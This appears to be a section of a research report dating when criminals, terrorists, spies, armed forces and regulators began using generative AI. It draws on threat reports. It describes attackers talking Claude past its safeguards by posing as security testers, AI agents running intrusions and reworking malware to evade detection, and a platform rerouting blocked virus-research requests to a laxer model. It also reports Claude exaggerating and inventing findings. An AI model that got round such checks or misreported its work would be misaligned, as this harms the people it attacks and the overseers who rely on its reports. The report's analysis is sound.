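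The sources also disagree about how well safeguards work. Forum users complained from late 2024 that jailbreaks, which are ways of talking a model out of its restrictions, were hard to find and stopped working within days or a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make crime harder to commit on a large scale, but Talos saw attackers get past them with one sentence. People who ask for jailbreaks on a forum are mostly those whom a model has refused, whereas Talos studied people who were already getting work done. The forum evidence therefore probably overstates how well safeguards work, and the Talos evidence probably understates it. Requests for ordinary code or friendly conversation may not need a jailbreak. Safeguards therefore seem to work best when the request itself reveals the crime, which requests for help with fraud seldom do.

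Generative AI has lowered the skill barrier most for criminals who already had some skill and for those whose business was sending bulk messages.

### Terrorists

There is less evidence of terrorist use, and most of it concerns propaganda. In November 2023 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps internet companies find terrorist material, said it had archived more than 5,000 AI-generated items from terrorists and other violent extremists, and described this use as experimental. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, supporters of the Islamic State made news bulletins with AI-generated presenters. Supporters are easier to find than members, and there is little public evidence that the group's leaders organised the work.

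In May 2025 a man blew himself up outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The FBI called it an act of terrorism, and investigators said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives. A soldier who set off an explosion in a truck in Las Vegas that January had also consulted a chatbot, ChatGPT, but the FBI treated that case as a suicide rather than terrorism.

It is unclear whether either man needed AI's help. Information about explosives was available long before chatbots, and the soldier had served in the special forces. Extremists were also making effective propaganda without AI, and a shortage of videos has rarely held a terrorist group back. Companies that host models keep records that police can obtain, which should deter anyone planning an attack. These are good reasons to doubt that AI has made much difference so far, but they do not change the dates when terrorists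 first used it, because unnecessary use still counts as use.

Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for weapons, including a rocket the group had tested in the field. The Houthis control most of northern Yemen and run their own arms industry, so the group may have belonged to them. The group already had the hardware and the expertise. This matches the Islamic State's drone programme, which also depended on holding territory.

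### First and routine use by type of crime

In January 2024, almost five years after the call to the energy company, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent thieves about $25 million following a video meeting with fake versions of his colleagues. Two famous frauds do not show that criminals routinely use fake voices and faces against companies, and most forum discussion of doing so was still speculation or a reaction to the news. Romance scammers provide better evidence of routine use, because some of them described using cloned voices in their daily work.

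Generating images of child sexual abuse became a routine criminal use of AI unusually early. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, counted more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to a single forum in one month of 2023 and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal under British law. The people who make these images often want the images themselves rather than money, so defining criminals as people who break the law for profit would exclude many of them.

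The table lists terrorists separately from criminals, as it does for drones. Its earliest date for sexual images of real people is for the $50 "stripping" app, which counts as criminal use only if its sellers were criminals.

| Type of use | First use | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud with an imitated voice or face | March 2019, on an insurer's account | By early 2025 in some romance scams; unclear for fraud against companies |
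| Spam websites and other bulk text | By 2023 | 2023–2024 |
| Romance scams and invented companions | By late 2023 | By 2025; on a very large scale by April 2026 |
| Sexual images of real people, made for sale | June 2019, if the app counts; spring 2023 on crime forums | 2023 |
| Images of child sexual abuse | By 2023 | 2023 |
| Malware and other code | December 2022 | 2025 among accounts that Anthropic banned; January 2026 on open forums |
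| Data theft and extortion carried out largely by AI agents | Mid-2025 | By mid-2026, in a small number of groups |
| Exploiting unknown software flaws with AI help | By May 2026 | None known |
| Terrorist propaganda | By 2023 | From about 2024, among supporters |
| Planning of terrorist attacks | By May 2025 | None known |

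## Generative AI in intelligence services and armed forces

Whether militaries used generative AI before criminals depends on whether the military includes covert units, meaning intelligence services and the hackers and propagandists who work for states. These units were using computer-generated faces by September 2020 and possibly by June 2019. The first suspected criminal use, the imitated voice in the British energy fraud, dates from March 2019, so covert units and criminals may have started at almost the same time. Regular armed forces, which get their equipment through official channels, began testing language models in 2023.

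A state hacker can open an ordinary account with a generative AI tool under a false name, much as a criminal would, but an army officer has to wait for a contract, a security review and permission to type official information into the tool.

### Invented faces and newsreaders

In June 2019 the Associated Press reported that a LinkedIn account in the name of Katie Jones, a fictitious employee of a Washington think tank, had connected with officials and policy experts. Specialists who examined the profile photograph concluded that a computer had generated it. American officials had warned that foreign spies recruited people on LinkedIn, but nobody has shown who ran this account.

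In February 2019, the chip company Nvidia released the code for a convincing face generator, and a free website soon showed a new face each time the page loaded. Propagandists could use it without money or technical skill. In September 2020, Facebook and Twitter removed accounts promoting Peace Data, a site posing as a news outlet. Facebook linked the site to people associated with Russia's Internet Research Agency, the company that had interfered in the 2016 American election. Peace Data's invented editors had generated faces, but the site hired real freelance journalists to write many of its articles.

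In August 2022, Graphika, a company that analyses social media, and the Stanford Internet Observatory described a network of fake pro-American accounts aimed mainly at the Middle East and Central Asia. Some of the accounts used AI-generated faces as profile pictures. Meta later linked the network to people associated with the US military, so these pictures may be the earliest publicly known American military use of generative AI. By the end of that year, Meta was finding such pictures in more than two-thirds of the deceptive networks it removed, though not all of those networks worked for states.

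Video came later and worked badly. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers used a television station's website to post a fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. The head did not match the body, and Zelensky answered with a real video. Nobody has proved who made the fake. Late in 2022, Graphika found pro-Chinese accounts sharing news bulletins read by AI-generated presenters, which it had not seen a state-aligned campaign do before. The presenters came from a commercial service that companies use for training videos. None of the bulletins got more than about 300 views.

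### State hackers with chatbot accounts

On 14 February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had found five state-linked hacking groups using OpenAI's models and closed their accounts. Two groups were Chinese, one was Russian, one Iranian and one North Korean. The groups had asked for help with translation, background research and ordinary programming, and Microsoft had not seen any of them use the models in a significant attack. Microsoft connected the Russian group to military intelligence and the Iranian one to the Revolutionary Guard. Both organisations belong to their countries' armed forces, so covert units can be military as well as civilian.

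Criminals were posting about ChatGPT within three weeks of its release, while the state hackers' accounts became public more than a year later. The gap is probably weak evidence of who started first, because criminals boast on forums and state hackers keep quiet until a company catches them.

Covert units were using generative AI routinely by the end of 2025 at the latest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes many government-backed groups using AI at every stage of an attack in the last quarter of that year, especially to study targets and deceive them.

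### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms that a handful of the break-in attempts succeeded.

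A human operator chose each target. The group's own software divided the attack into small technical tasks and assigned them to several copies of Claude, which studied the target's network, looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted what they stole. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. They stepped in mainly to approve the next stage, such as moving from studying a network to attacking it.

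Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, while a person spent five to twenty minutes on the decisions. In both cases, people contributed at most a seventh of the working time. The estimate measures effort, not success. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

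Many security specialists were unconvinced by Anthropic's announcement. *AI as Cyberattacker* (Schneier, 2025) quoted it, and readers relayed complaints in the comments that it was marketing and lacked technical traces that defenders could search for in their own networks. One reader replied that such traces might not have helped much because the attackers had mostly used freely available tools. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that Anthropic had another motive, to frighten governments into restricting open-weight models.

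Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that the attackers worked for the Chinese state, so the missing evidence matters most for that claim. It matters less for the claim that AI can run most of an attack, because investigators at other companies have since described similar cases. Anthropic also reported that Claude made up results, an admission that would be unusual in an advertisement.

Spies were not clearly ahead of criminals in using AI for cyberattacks. The extortion case that Anthropic reported in August 2025 had already involved the same agent, though a person directed more of the work. The Chinese group was the first publicly reported to have automated most of an attack, but others may have done so unnoticed.

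In February 2026 CyberScoop reported that Google had seen no state group use its Gemini models to automate large parts of an attack. John Hultquist, a senior analyst at Google, suggested that some spies might avoid doing so because fast, large-scale attacks are easier to notice. Detection matters less to extortionists, who reveal the theft when they demand payment, than to spies, who may hope to read a ministry's e-mail for years. Criminals could therefore adopt full automation before intelligence services do, even if both have the same tools.

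### From one group to "every class of actors"

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the Chinese group's way of working had spread to "every class of actors we investigated", from state services to lone individuals. Much of the software did not come from spies, so this is not clear evidence of trickle-down from them to everyone else. Several groups used free attack programs that anyone could download, and these did much the same job as the Chinese group's private system. The finding also covers only the cases that Anthropic chose to investigate.

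Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it. Anthropic no longer considers this a reliable clue, according to *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026). If that is right, investigators will find it harder to tell states from criminals, and therefore to say which of them used a new method first.

Anthropic's most detailed state case involved a Russian-speaking group whose behaviour matched Midnight Blizzard's, which the American and British governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted Ukrainian officials, European ministries and companies that make drone parts. It copied a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North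 African government agency. AI agents did most of the routine work, including reworking the group's malware when security products detected it, while the human operator mainly adjusted the agents' instructions.

Otto writes that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. Anthropic counted the organisations that the group targeted, including some that appeared only in the group's plans or preliminary searches.

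Another espionage operation, in the Chinese city of Changsha, is harder to classify. At least two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a security company. The group targeted about fifty organisations and ran thirteen AI agents that gathered foreign military and government publications on a schedule. In one month, one of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible software flaws. The material the group collected suited the Chinese state's interests, but Anthropic does not name an agency that employed or paid the students. Like the West German hackers who sold their finds to the KGB, they belong to more than one actor class.

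AI also changed how propagandists worked but did less to help them reach an audience. Anthropic described nine influence operations, and most of their material drew little or no genuine response. In one, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of them seem to have drawn almost no engagement, and Anthropic found no evidence that a government had directed the work. In the Central African Republic, by contrast, a Russian operator used Claude to prepare daily material for a radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had founded in 2017. That operation reached real listeners because it already had a transmitter. The operator also had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia.

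States used the same models for surveillance. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, summarises a China-linked operation that searched more than 100 WhatsApp groups for Uyghurs in Syria whom it could pay or pressure to inform on armed groups. The operator did not speak Arabic, so Claude wrote the messages in the Syrian dialect and translated the replies. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build much of a system for monitoring 25 million phones. Both jobs would once have needed a team of linguists or engineers. In terms of the adoption rule, AI reduced the specialist skill needed by governments that already had the motive.

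### Google's November warning and differences between states

On 16 November 2026 Google described what it believed was the first attack that AI had carried out with no human involved at any stage. According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, the system compared software before and after security updates, worked out which flaws the updates had fixed, and attacked websites that had not yet installed them. In the 2025 campaign, people had still approved the main steps.

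Google identified the attackers only as Russian speakers, based on comments in their code. Nothing so far shows that they worked for a state. They attacked French media, entertainment and education websites, which are unusual targets for an intelligence service. They also deleted rival intruders' tools from the machines they entered, which suggests competition between criminals.

The same publication mentions a China-linked group that was building an automated attack system, probably for espionage. In September, SecurityWeek had described a similar Chinese project that was still experimental. If criminals carried out the French attacks, they reached full automation while at least one state group was still developing it.

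Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. AI may have caused much of this increase, but the count also depends on how hard defenders look, and defenders have AI too. Attackers' AI output is often poor. When developers fixed two flaws in a common web programming language in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, but most did not work.

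States adopt generative AI at different speeds, and so do units within a state. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) finds that North Korean groups are all expanding their use of AI but are at different stages. TrendAI's *From State AI Ecosystems to Global APT Cyberthreats* compares China, Russia, North Korea and Iran and looks to each country's circumstances to explain their differences. A single date for "covert use" therefore shows only when the fastest unit in the fastest country began. An agency with thousands of skilled hackers gains less from a chatbot than an understaffed one does, but it has more people who might try one.

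### Weapons designers and virologists

Anthropic's September 2026 publication also covers six cases of work on conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. None clearly involved a regular military unit. The users were researchers, manufacturers, freelancers and a buyer at a Moscow design bureau. Contractors count as part of the military under the definition used so far, so several of these cases are still military use.

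The user with the closest link to an army was a Chinese researcher with ties to the Academy of Military Sciences, part of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researcher used Claude to build software for planning attacks on radars and air defences, and partway through its 12 versions changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Another Chinese user drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to stop torpedoes, and had Claude critique each draft as a hostile reviewer. Weapons programmes involve a lot of office work like this.

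In Russia, a small freelance team wrote software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose human targets without a person's approval. The team tested parts of it on real circuit boards. Its members claimed to have government funding, which Anthropic could not confirm. The Yemeni group's guided rocket appears to have failed its test, and the group returned to Claude within hours to ask why. A separate Iran-linked user compiled handbooks on American warships from public photographs, transponder signals and satellite images.

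In all four cases of weapons design, the users already had the expertise and equipment. Claude did work that programmers and clerks would otherwise have done, which may have saved months.

The five biology cases are more ambiguous still, because they involved working scientists, most with links to state laboratories or research programmes. In one, Claude's safeguards blocked a grant application for research on making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily or escape the immune system. The applicants were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. They were using a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developer began sending such requests to a more permissive model from another company. In another case, Claude took about an hour to write a user's complete grant application on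 a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The proposed research aimed to weaken a virus, but researchers could also learn from it how to make one more dangerous.

Anthropic does not accuse any of these scientists of planning harm, and the same research could lead to vaccines. It found about 35 research projects in 30 days of activity connected with institutions in states it considers adversaries, and most were ordinary civilian science. The cases are therefore good evidence that state-backed biologists use American models despite the ban on their countries, but weak evidence of a weapons programme. Still, some Soviet scientists worked for Biopreparat without knowing its purpose, so the cases should not be dismissed entirely.

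### Armed forces and their chatbots

Armed forces used other kinds of AI long before ChatGPT. In 1991 the US military used a planning program to schedule transport for the Gulf War. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, trained software to pick out vehicles and people in drone footage. These systems sort, label or schedule existing things rather than generate new ones. Counting them and generative AI as one technology would put armies decades ahead of hobbyists with chatbots, much as counting the Kettering Bug and the DJI Phantom together did for drones. The boundary is less clear in current products, because Maven's software now includes language models.

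In July 2023 Bloomberg reported that the US military was testing five language models in an exercise, and that some of the tests used secret information. The Air Force colonel in charge said that one model had answered a request in ten minutes that would normally have taken staff hours or days. Trials counted as first use for military drones and computer networks, so July 2023 is a reasonable date for first use by regular forces, about seven months after ChatGPT's release.

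The following month, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima to find out where the Pentagon could use generative AI safely. By November 2023 it had found more than 180 possible uses, but Hicks said most commercial systems were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles. The task force closed in December 2024, and a new office took over to get tools into use faster.

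Individual services introduced their own tools before it finished. In June 2024 the Air Force opened an experimental chatbot, NIPRGPT, on the military's unclassified network, and the Army had one of its own. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which offered Google's Gemini to about three million military and civilian staff and contractors. More than a million people had used it within about two months. Use on that scale can fairly be called routine, at least for office work, although some of those people may have tried it only once.

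Chinese forces have relied more on open-weight models. In June 2024 researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions that they had built on Meta's Llama. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce this. Reuters reported on the paper that November, and a few days later Meta gave American defence agencies permission to use Llama. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen PLA purchasing notices that mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though the notices don't show whether the PLA received or used the models.

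Reports of use in operations are harder to check, since most rely on unnamed officials or leaked documents:

- An American Marine unit in the Pacific used generative AI during 2024 to analyse foreign news and other public information, as its officers told MIT Technology Review.
- The Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the attack of 7 October 2023. Some of it was for transcribing and translating intercepted conversations, and not all of the technology was generative.
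- The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and again in strikes on Iran that began in late February. In the Iranian case, the tasks reportedly included assessing intelligence and identifying targets.

The Marines' account is the most reliable because they described their own work, and it puts the first operational use in 2024.

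### Procurement and secrecy

GenAI.mil arrived three years after ChatGPT opened to the public, mainly because getting permission took time. Chatbots cost very little by military standards, so money did not cause the delay. They also do not threaten the standing of pilots or ship captains, so they avoid the kind of resistance that adoption-capacity theory stresses.

Keeping work secret is the first difficulty, because the developer of a hosted model can see what staff type. For this reason, the US Space Force told its members in September 2023 to stop using hosted models on government systems. One case shows that the concern is justified. Anthropic found that the Chinese company Moonshot had been secretly passing some of its customers' requests to Claude, including requests from a customer that probably had ties to the PLA and was doing surveillance work. That customer's material reached an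 American company without the customer knowing.

Classified networks have no connection to the internet, so a supplier has to install a separate copy of the model inside them. Microsoft did this with GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies in May 2024, more than a year after the public could use the model. Bloomberg reported that the project had taken 18 months. Open-weight models are easier to install on such networks, which helps explain their appeal to the PLA. The researcher who planned attacks on targets in Taiwan had connected the software to both Claude and a model running on an internal network.

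One office can block a tool that another has approved. In 2025 the US Army blocked the Air Force's NIPRGPT from Army networks because of worries about data security.

American intelligence agencies help test this explanation, because they are as secretive as the groups in Anthropic's reports but buy their software legally. If secrecy made an organisation quick to adopt AI, they should have been among the first. Judging by the available dates, their timing was closer to that of the regular forces. The CIA was still building its own chatbot in September 2023, and by May 2024 thousands of analysts across the American agencies were using it. But the agencies may have run earlier trials that they never disclosed. Threat reports from American developers also mostly describe America's opponents, and companies have little reason to report a paying government customer for misuse.

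### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also restrict what an army does with a model. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026). It loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the court's opinion:

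| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Claude a supply-chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders its removal within 180 days |
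| 25 September | A federal appeals court upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's continuing influence over its models was itself a security risk. Unlike a seller of dynamite, a company that trains and updates a model can keep changing how its product behaves. Anthropic replied, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without signs of hostility. It also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with a California court's ruling on a parallel designation.

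On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court, which had not yet announced a decision, would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the same court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and agreeing to a rehearing would not mean that Anthropic wins. The appeals ruling still stood in the last weeks of 2026.

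The dispute did not delay the Pentagon's first use of generative AI, because Claude was already in its systems. It was installed widely enough that the department needed up to 180 days to remove it. The department also had other suppliers, including Google. The dispute may have a larger effect on future contracts, if companies drop restrictions to avoid the same treatment.

Suppliers' terms mainly slow down the users who obey them. The Pentagon had a contract, so it had to argue about the wording, while the Yemeni rocket builders and the Russian spies used Claude without permission until Anthropic found and banned them.

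### Dates for covert units and regular forces

The first three rows cover propagandists and spies whose links to a state vary in strength. The row for weapons design includes contractors.

| Military user | Type of use | First use | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert units | Generated faces | June 2019 (suspected); September 2020 (tied to Russia) | By 2022 |
| Covert units | Chatbots for research, translation and code | By February 2024 | By the end of 2025 |
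| Covert units | Attacks run largely by AI agents | September 2025 | By August 2026, in a few groups |
| Regular forces | Language models for staff work | July 2023, in a US exercise | December 2025, with GenAI.mil |
| Regular forces | Support for operations | 2024 | Unclear |
| Military researchers and contractors | Military chatbots built on open-weight models | By June 2024, in China | Unclear |
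| Military researchers and contractors | Weapons design | By mid-2026 | None known |

Hobbyists were training text generators in 2015, before either covert units or regular forces adopted generative AI. The pattern of militaries adopting a technology before hobbyists therefore does not hold for generative AI, unless some service secretly had a model years before anyone else.

If only regular forces count, militaries did not adopt generative AI before criminals. Their first known trial came more than six months after criminals began experimenting with ChatGPT and more than four years after the suspected voice fraud. If covert units also count, the order is unclear. The suspected fraud and the LinkedIn profile were three months apart, and nobody has proved that the voice on the telephone was artificial or that the profile belonged to a spy.

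## Generative AI among regulators

China had binding rules on generative AI six months before the first known trial of language models by a regular armed force. Regulators therefore don't seem to always come last, though this depends on what counts as regulating. A government can apply a general law to AI, write a new rule for it, or enforce a rule against somebody, and years may separate these steps. This report has so far counted only new rules aimed at the technology.

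### China's rules on synthetic media

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules in January 2022 on "deep synthesis", which covers text, images, sound and video made with deep learning and similar methods. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), a translation from Stanford University, shows that the draft already required labels and content controls. The agency adopted the final text on 3 November 2022 and issued it on 25 November, and the rules took effect on 10 January 2023 (Cyberspace Administration of China, *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services*, 2022).

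The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) require companies to verify their users' real identities, keep logs and label output that might mislead the public. If a service can alter faces or voices, the company must tell users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they alter. The definition of deep synthesis includes "question-and-answer dialogues" as well as face swapping and voice imitation. The government issued the provisions five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the drafters cannot have been reacting to it.

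In May 2023 police in Gansu province detained a man they suspected of using ChatGPT to write false reports of a fatal train crash. News coverage linked the case to the new rules, but he was suspected of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", an offence under ordinary criminal law. The register of services is better evidence that the rules were in use. Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023) reports 41 entries that June, including a large language model from the search company Baidu.

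The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued a second set of rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), on 10 July, and they took effect on 15 August. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or tools that a company uses only internally.

Legislators had written narrower rules earlier. From July 2019, Virginia's law against sharing sexual images without consent also covered faked ones. That September, Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video shortly before an election in order to influence the result. China has required labels on AI-made audio and video since January 2020.

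### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used existing law to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking its Italian users. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) cites the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, and a rule that lets the president act alone in an emergency.

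WilmerHale's *Italy’s Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023) summarises the Garante's concerns. The authority thought OpenAI had processed people's data unlawfully and had no system for keeping children out. A bug had also shown some users the titles of another person's chats. The Garante's concerns did not include fraud or malware. It then listed the changes it wanted by 30 April, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

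The Garante had issued a similar order against Replika, a companion chatbot, on 2 February 2023. This appears to be the first time anyone enforced a general law against a generative AI service, and it came roughly three weeks after China's rules took effect.

The Garante acted quickly against OpenAI because it used an existing law. In November 2024 it imposed its largest penalty on the company, a €15 million fine, but a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). The judgment rested almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land (2026), so it leaves open whether ChatGPT had broken the law.

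### The AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. The proposal classified AI systems by their intended use, such as screening job applicants, and required little of generative AI beyond labels on deepfakes. A chatbot has no single intended use, so during the negotiations the European Parliament and the member states added separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks.

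The Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. The dates below include the changes in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Power to enforce those duties |
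| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside other products, originally due in August 2027 |

All developers of general-purpose models must document them and have a copyright policy. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. For the first year that these duties applied, the European Commission's AI Office could not penalise developers that ignored them. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first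 requests for information*).

The EU postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were late. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that only eight member states had told the Commission about their national contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Regulators moved early and then partly retreated, as they had with American export controls on encryption, but the EU kept the original date for the duties on general-purpose models.

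### American rules

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that applied the export-control term "dual-use" to AI models. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating cyberattacks. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

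The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make AI developers report their training plans and safety tests to the government. Until officials set a permanent threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was trained with about a fifth of that, according to outside estimates. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued and before the Commerce Department had completed a permanent reporting rule. No company is known to have paid a penalty under the order.

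Congress has still not passed a general AI law. Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026) found dozens of AI bills in September 2026. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), only a weak measure on electricity costs had a chance before the November elections. The main federal statute aimed at generative AI, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, is much narrower. It criminalizes publishing sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated images. Since May 2026, it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

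States have gone further. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after industry lobbying. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the law's effect also depends on implementation choices that California is still making. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, though New York's does not take effect until January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

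Colorado passed a law in 2024 on AI used for decisions such as hiring, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) gives the new compliance deadline as 1 January 2027. Colorado would appear under 2024 in a list of laws by date passed, although no company has yet had to comply.

### How the definition moves regulators

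The table compares six possible dates for the arrival of regulators with the first-use dates of the other groups.

| What counts as regulating | Date | Already using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| A general law covers AI (GDPR) | May 2018 | Hobbyists |
| A rule covers one harmful use (Virginia) | July 2019 | Hobbyists; probably criminals; possibly covert units |
| A rule covers generative AI as a whole (China) | January 2023 | Hobbyists, criminals, covert units |
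| A regulator enforces a general law (Italy, against Replika) | February 2023 | Hobbyists, criminals, covert units |
| Companies register under a rule written for AI (China) | June 2023 | Hobbyists, criminals, covert units |
| A regulator starts enforcing the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models (EU) | August 2026 | All of them, including regular forces |

Regular armed forces began testing language models in July 2023, so regulators came before them on every measure except the last. If covert units count as military, regulators are last from January 2023 onwards. Counting older general laws, such as those against fraud, would put regulators ahead of even the hobbyists.

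January 2023, when China's rules took effect, is the best date for the first regulation of generative AI as a whole. That was nearly four years after the suspected voice fraud against the British energy company, but only three weeks after the first forum post about writing malicious code with ChatGPT. Criminals used generative AI before regulators acted, but most routine criminal use dates from 2023 or later, so China's rules were in force before much of it.

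The date given for regulators as a group is the date of the first country's rule, even though one country's rules may not protect people elsewhere. China's rules, for example, did not protect fraud victims in Britain. Early rules also don't necessarily bind groups that adopt the technology later. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so European armies can adopt such systems without complying with it.

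### Why some regulators were early

The Garante already had a statute, investigators and emergency powers when ChatGPT appeared. In terms of the adoption rule, Europe had done the work of agreeing on a law years before. Privacy regulators elsewhere were in a similar position. Canada's regulator opened an investigation on 4 April 2023 after a complaint about the use of personal information without consent, according to Clifford Chance (2023). These regulators quickly spotted the harms their laws described, which is probably why Italy's order concerned data and children instead of crime.

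China also had data laws to build on, but its rules come at least as much from its control of the media. The rules require services to "adhere to the correct political direction" and to register if they could sway public opinion or mobilise people. A government that already supervised news sites and required real names online could extend those controls to synthetic media fairly easily. The agencies did not need a vote in parliament and took ten months to go from draft to final rules, while the EU took more than three years to go from proposal to law. The text is only indirect evidence of the drafters' motives, and it also requires companies to guard against telecommunications fraud.

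The EU's newest AI ban, on nudification tools, was a response to public alarm. Early in 2026, people used X's Grok to make thousands of nude images of real people, including minors (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). European legislators added the ban to the AI Act that July, and it took effect in December. Offenders risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

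That was fast by European standards, but an app for "stripping" photographed women had gone on sale as early as June 2019. Alarm over a scandal speeds up the rule that follows, but most of the delay here came before the scandal. Enforcement may add further delay, since 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for it.

None of these rules began as the early controls on genetic engineering did, with researchers halting their own experiments before Asilomar.

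### An early law and an unforeseen harm

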